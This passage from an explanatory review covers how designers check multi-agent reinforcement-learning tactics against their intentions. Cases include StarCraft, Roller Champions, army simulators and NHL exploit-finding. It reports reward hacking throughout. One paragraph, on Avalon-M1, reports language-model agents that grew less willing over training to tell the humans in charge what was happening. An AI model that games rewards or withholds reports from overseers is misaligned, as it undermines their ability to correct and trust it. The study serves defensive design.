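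The tests should also use new opponents, because a tactic may work only against the habits of the opponents the team trained with. Atif and colleagues froze one set of trained predators and trained fresh prey against them. On the small grid with unlimited stamina, the new prey survived 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the original prey. In both cases where an ordinary pair of predators did better than its parts, independent learners were hunting centrally trained prey. Repeating the tests against opponents from other training runs, and against a few hand-written ones, would show whether the coordination depends on the opponents.

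## Checking learned strategies against the designers' intentions

In early experiments with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, whose units act separately, the units learned to run out of the area where the trained policies controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle. The reward kept rising, and the researchers thought their teams were learning to fight until they watched some games. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include this episode in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts.

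Running out of bounds was a genuine, recurring tactic that nobody had programmed, and it worked. A count would have found it, and no test of coordination would have shown that the researchers didn't want it. That takes a separate check, with four steps:

1. Before training, the designers write down which tactics they want, tolerate and forbid.
2. After training, they sort each tactic that the team uses into one of these groups.
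3. For each tactic, they accept it, change the rules of the game or simulator, change the reward, or block the action.
4. If they changed anything, they retrain the team and sort its tactics again.

### Writing down the intentions

A person or a program should be able to check each entry on the list against recorded play. "At least one unit stays near the base in 95% of time steps" is specific enough to check, while "defend well" is too vague. Percentages suit behaviour that designers want often but not always. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used entries of this kind for a single agent that had to find its way to a goal. The agent had to look at a marker 90% of the time, and to stay off forbidden ground and keep some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

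The tolerated group is for tactics that the designers didn't plan but can accept. Without this group, the designers would have to fix every such tactic, and each fix requires more training and may cause new problems. Some tactics will fit no entry, and the safest default is then to hold the policy back until someone has decided about them.

The list should also state the system's purpose, which is often something other than winning. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) points out that unbeatable opponents spoil the fun of video games, and that designers need control over how computer-controlled players behave.

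### A teammate that leaves the scoring to others

The game company Electronic Arts wanted a computer-controlled teammate in a team sports game to complement the human player, defending if the human liked to attack and attacking if the human liked to defend. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) distinguish an agent's skill (how efficiently it completes its task) from its style (how it plays). They trained teammates in a simple two-a-side simulator. Each learned player chose only its own actions, so the team had no central controller. Each player received 1 point when its team scored and lost 1 when the opponents scored. It also gained 0.8 for winning the ball and lost 0.8 for losing it.

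The first learned player had a weak, rule-based partner and became the team's attacker. It scored 54% of the goals in its matches, and its partner scored 20%. Zhao and colleagues then trained a second player, with the same reward, to be the first player's partner. The second player scored 26% of the goals and the first scored 50%. Zhao and colleagues describe the second player as defensive because it protected the goal, won the ball back and passed it forward.

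The team's share of the goals hardly changed, from 74% to 76%, so results alone would not have shown that the two learned players had different styles. But the evidence that the second player was defensive is fairly weak. The published figures cover goals and possession but not passes or tackles, and the second player would also have scored less if it were an attacker with fewer chances. The partners were also programs used in place of people.

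When the researchers repeated the training with PPO, the agent learned an unwanted tactic. Once it had the ball, it wandered around in its own half until time ran out, and nobody scored. The rule-based opponents never chased a ball carrier there. Zhao and colleagues say the training got stuck on a poor policy. The reward probably contributed, since an agent that attacked risked losing 0.8 points along with the ball. The designers could have made the opponents chase the ball, dropped the reward for possession or limited how long a player may hold the ball. The tactic broke no rule of the simulator, but a list of requirements that included the designers' purpose would have ruled it out.

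### Finding the tactics to sort

Automatic detectors can help find suspicious behaviour. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested such detectors on 15,247 training episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and custom tasks. The detectors caught 81.7% of the exploits, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged contained one. In a project where exploits are rarer, a larger share of the flagged episodes would be false alarms.

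Another approach is to train agents to look for exploits. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, did this in the ice hockey game NHL 26, training one attacker against the game's own goalkeeper. Twenty runs of ordinary training found only two ways of scoring. Their method, RAID, trains agents one after another and gives no reward for a goal that resembles an earlier agent's, meaning the same type of shot taken within 2 metres of the earlier one. Ten agents took 14 hours to train and found ten ways of scoring. When the researchers first showed RAID's results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

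RAID can't distinguish exploits from good moves that the designers intended, so people still have to sort them. It also depends on someone's definition of a strategy. Some agents scored without shooting, and the program at first failed to record these strategies because it was written to look for a shot. For teams, the designers would have to define when two tactics are similar, which is harder than comparing shots. Fuchs and colleagues leave games with several players to future work.

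### An army commander in two simulators

The US Army Research Laboratory's experiments show why someone has to inspect the finished policy. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes "artificial commanders" trained to lead one side of a fictional battle. The researchers built the battle in both a modified version of StarCraft II and OpSim, a military planning simulator.

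In StarCraft II, a single network acted as a central controller, receiving images of the map and issuing the orders. It gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and for crossing a river bed, and lost 10 for each of its own units destroyed and for retreating. It earned slightly more reward and lost fewer units than a human player, but the comparison included only one person, who played ten battles.

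The OpSim commander was compared with a stronger baseline, a set of rules written by military experts. Over 100 test battles, the learned commander lost about 0.4 units on average, compared with about 4 under the rules, and destroyed 8.4 enemy units instead of 5.4. It did this by fighting with its strongest units and keeping the vulnerable ones out of the way. It is less clear how centralised the control was, because the inputs that Goecks and colleagues list, such as position, fuel and whether the enemy is firing, appear to describe one unit at a time.

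In early experiments, a flaw in the simulator let a commander send armoured units across terrain that the designers had meant to be impassable. Goecks and colleagues report that such exploits are often found only when someone carefully examines the finished policy. By then, much computing time may be lost. Their StarCraft II agents needed more than 40 million training steps, which took at least five days at about 8 million steps a day. Inspecting saved copies of the policy every day would reveal many flaws sooner.

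Goecks and colleagues also worry that a learned commander will sacrifice units whenever this brings a higher reward, which a human commander might not accept. In StarCraft II, losing one unit to destroy two yields a net gain of 10 points. In OpSim, losing a unit subtracts 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01 points per kilometre from the destination. Ten steps at a distance of 10 kilometres therefore subtract as much as a lost unit, so a policy could gain by sacrificing a unit if this saved more than ten such steps.

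The low losses in OpSim don't show whether the commander would sacrifice units for a higher score, because that battle may have offered few chances to do so. A better test would use battles in which sacrifices raise the score, and count how often the commander makes them. A larger penalty for losses may not solve the problem, since it can teach a policy to avoid fighting, as happened at one stage to Kieto's team of heroes. Goecks and colleagues say the balance is hard to find in practice.

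### Roller Champions

Ubisoft's work on the skating game Roller Champions is the fullest published account of sorting and repairing a team's tactics. In the game, two teams of three skate round an oval track. A team must carry the ball through a series of checkpoints in order before it can score. Further laps make the goal worth more, but the team loses all its progress if the opponents get the ball. Ubisoft wanted computer players that were fun to play with and against, partly to replace people who lose their connection mid-game.

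The teams had no central controller. Each skater received 78 numbers describing itself, the ball and the other players, and chose its own action and direction (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*). The skaters probably shared one network, since the paper mentions only one. They received the same team reward, and a skater could call for a pass.

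The reward was 0.05 times the checkpoint's number for passing a checkpoint, and 2 for each point scored. Iskander and colleagues also tried to encourage two tactics, passing and skating on the walls of the track, by giving a bonus for each. In both cases, the skaters soon stopped trying to score and collected the bonus instead.

The bonus for wall skating was at most 0.003 points at a time, so a skater had to collect the maximum 667 times to match one point scored. It could still compete with scoring because it came immediately, whereas a goal takes a long series of moves by several players. The training episodes also ended with the first goal, so a team that scored gave up all further bonuses. Roy and colleagues warn that a bonus can teach an agent to put off the end of the episode in this way.

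Both tactics appeared even without the bonuses. One skater would take the ball through the first two checkpoints, pass to a teammate waiting at the third, and return to the goal line to receive the ball again. If opponents stood in the way, a skater sometimes bounced the ball off the wall to a teammate. Skaters also rode up the walls to escape opponents. These tactics help a team score, so the ordinary reward was enough to teach them. It is therefore worth checking whether a wanted tactic appears by itself before adding a reward for it.

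Two other tactics led the designers to change the game. In one, whole teams skated together throughout the match in early versions, which gave skaters extra speed for following closely behind another player (drafting). The designers weakened this bonus, and later teams spread out. Iskander and colleagues only suspected that the bonus had caused the crowding, and their training records suggest that teams may instead have spread out because they trained for longer. Skaters still tended to crowd together after 12 million training steps but used the whole arena by 20 million. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by training teams for equally long with and without the stronger bonus.

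The dodge move used to turn a skater sharply, which was hard to do with the normal controls. Skaters used it at the first checkpoint to reverse direction and make progress faster. The designers changed the move so that a skater now steps aside and continues in the same direction.

The designers could also choose between cautious and bold play with a single setting. Whenever one team earned a reward, the other lost that reward times a penalty multiplier. With the full penalty, teams defended carefully and never tried for goals worth several points. With half the penalty, they defended well and often tried for such goals. With no penalty, they learned to score them very quickly but took longer to learn to defend. Opponents could also gain by helping each other, since neither team lost anything when the other scored. Iskander and colleagues found self-play useful in preventing this.

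The designers did not always prefer the strongest policy. Coordinated tactics appeared after about 30 million steps, or 30 hours, and the teams continued to improve for up to 100 million steps. But after 60 million steps, the teams had settled on one strategy and become more predictable. A policy from 30 to 40 million steps could therefore be the better choice, although selecting by win rate alone would have ruled it out.

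### Choosing a repair

Dharna and colleagues recommend changing the reward if it encourages the wrong behaviour, and changing the environment if it allows something the designers thought was impossible. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge needed both changes. Its reward counted all damage to enemies, including damage to shields that grow back, so units let the enemy's shields recover and then shot them down again. Another team similarly spared the enemy's healer in SMAClite. Units also ran out of bounds, which was a fault in the environment, so the researchers changed what happens at the boundary.

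Designers can sometimes fix the same fault by changing either the environment or the reward. In the first version of hide-and-seek, the play area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added walls around the area and a penalty for leaving it. In a game for people, changing the rules also affects the human players, so designers should do it only if they would want the change even without the learned agents.

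Enforcing requirements by changing the reward gets harder with each one added. Roy and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for each violation of their three requirements, and tested 7 penalty sizes for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, many of the 7 training runs succeeded. With two requirements, 2 of 49 runs produced an agent that met both and still did its main task well. With all three, none of the 343 runs did.

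They propose to state each requirement as a limit and let the training procedure find the size of the penalty. If $J_C$ is how often the agent breaks a requirement and $d$ is how often it may do so, the penalty weight $\lambda$ changes after each batch of play:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty grows while the agent breaks the requirement too often and shrinks once it stays within the limit. Designers then only have to choose $d$, the share of the time the agent may break the requirement, such as 1%.

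Checking a team also requires working out whose actions caused a violation. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) describe three robots pushing a package past an obstacle. If the package is about to hit it, one robot should push sideways while the other two continue forward, but penalising all three equally can leave them stuck. The paper's method calculates how strongly each robot's action affects the violation and divides the penalty accordingly. These robots act separately, but a single penalty for the whole team causes a similar problem for a central controller, as the team reward did in Lux.

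| One obstacle, share of test runs | No limit | Equal penalties | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package reached the goal | 75.7% | 33.9% | 42.2% |
| Package never touched the obstacle | 10.4% | 33.4% | 82.0% |
| Both | 8.8% | 7.0% | 35.6% |

Dividing the penalty was clearly better than sharing it equally, but the team still reached the goal much less often than without a limit. A penalty of this kind makes a forbidden tactic rarer but does not rule it out, and the package still touched the obstacle in 18% of runs. With three obstacles, only 3.5% of runs met both requirements.

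A stricter method is to block the action. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state and, at every training step, removes the actions that are too risky. This requires a model of the environment, and the blocking is only as reliable as that model. If the simulator wrongly lets vehicles cross water, a model copied from it will contain the same error.

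Team tactics are harder to block because each order may be harmless on its own. Suppose the designers forbid the units from all leaving the base at the same time. With a factorised policy, a fixed block has to keep a particular unit at home. If the policy is autoregressive, the program can let units leave freely and stop the last one only if all the others have left.

If the agents learn separately, designers can also steer the team by acting on a single agent. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes this as an alternative to changing the environment. The other agents adapt to the changed teammate, and the aim is for the team to settle on behaviour that both completes the task and produces an additional outcome the designers want.

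### Checking again after a repair

If an exploit is absent after retraining, the repair may have worked, or the new training run may not have found the exploit. Two runs of RAID with different random seeds each found a strategy that the other missed. If each run has a one in five chance of finding an unrepaired exploit, five runs will all miss it about a third of the time, because $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

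Running the old policy again can't show whether the weakness is gone either. Fuchs and colleagues explain that even a slight change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make a trained attacker fail while the weakness is still there. Their human testers therefore have to imitate the exploit themselves. For a team tactic, a hand-written script could move the units through the same manoeuvre with small variations.

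A repair can also damage other behaviour. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network that positions a single goalkeeper in the soccer game EA SPORTS FC 25. Full training took about 12 hours, but further training of the existing network on the relevant situations could correct a weakness in 2 to 4 hours. Each correction increases the risk that the network loses an ability it had before. Designers should therefore check the whole list, including the wanted behaviour, after every repair. Sestini and colleagues note that systematic ways of evaluating learned game characters are still lacking.

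Wanted behaviour can fade during training if the reward doesn't cover it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to run an organisation of up to nine agents, which shared one network but had separate contexts. In safety tests at every stage of training, the agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions. But in two of three scenarios, they became less likely to tell the humans in charge what was happening as training progressed. Zarov and colleagues suspect this was because training never rewarded such reports, though they did not test that explanation.

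### Are exploits useful?

Goecks and colleagues consider exploits useful because a learning agent that finds a flaw helps the designers improve the simulator. Experience with Roller Champions supports this view. The skaters exposed a speed bonus that was probably too strong and a dodge move that turned too sharply. They also almost stopped using one combination of moves, which suggested it was too weak. In NHL 26, the sole purpose of the training was to find exploits.

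These benefits depend on someone finding the exploit before the system is in use and being able to repair it. Players who discover a weakness in a released goalkeeper can keep scoring from it until the company corrects it, which takes hours of training even when everything goes well. In a real operation, a plan that relies on a flaw in the simulator, such as sending vehicles across impassable ground, fails. One exploit can also hide others, because ordinary training tends to return to the best one it has found. The designers may have to repair that one before they see the next.

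It therefore makes sense to encourage exploits in test runs but treat them as faults in any policy that will be deployed. Tolerating an exploit is most defensible in a game, where it is easy to fix and a surprising tactic may even be fun.

In the table, a tactic is directly rewarded if a term in the reward function rewards the behaviour itself, and indirectly rewarded if the behaviour only helps to earn other rewards.

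| Tactic | Control | Rewarded | Wanted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roller Champions: passing to a waiting teammate | Separate choices | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Roller Champions: skating on walls to avoid opponents | Separate choices | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Roller Champions: skating on walls for the bonus | Separate choices | Directly | No | No, bonus removed |
| Roller Champions: skating together for extra speed | Separate choices | Indirectly | No | No, rule changed |
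| Roller Champions: dodging to reverse direction | Separate choices | Indirectly | No | No, rule changed |
| Army simulators: keeping vulnerable units back | Learned commander, degree unclear | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Army simulators: crossing impassable terrain | Learned commander, simulator not named | Indirectly | No | Repair not described |
| Army simulators: sacrificing units for reward | Learned commander | Indirectly | Doubtful | Unresolved |
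| Team sports: defending while a teammate attacks | Separate choices | Partly, through possession | Yes | Yes |
| Team sports: holding the ball until time runs out | Separate choices | Indirectly | No | Repair not described |
| StarCraft: letting enemy shields recover | Separate choices | Directly | No | No, exploit patched |
| StarCraft: leaving the area of control | Separate choices | Indirectly | No | No, environment changed |
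| Hide-and-seek: running away behind a wall | Shared network, separate choices | Indirectly | No | No, environment and reward changed |
| Hide-and-seek: box surfing | Shared network, separate choices | Indirectly | Not planned, but useful to the study | Yes |
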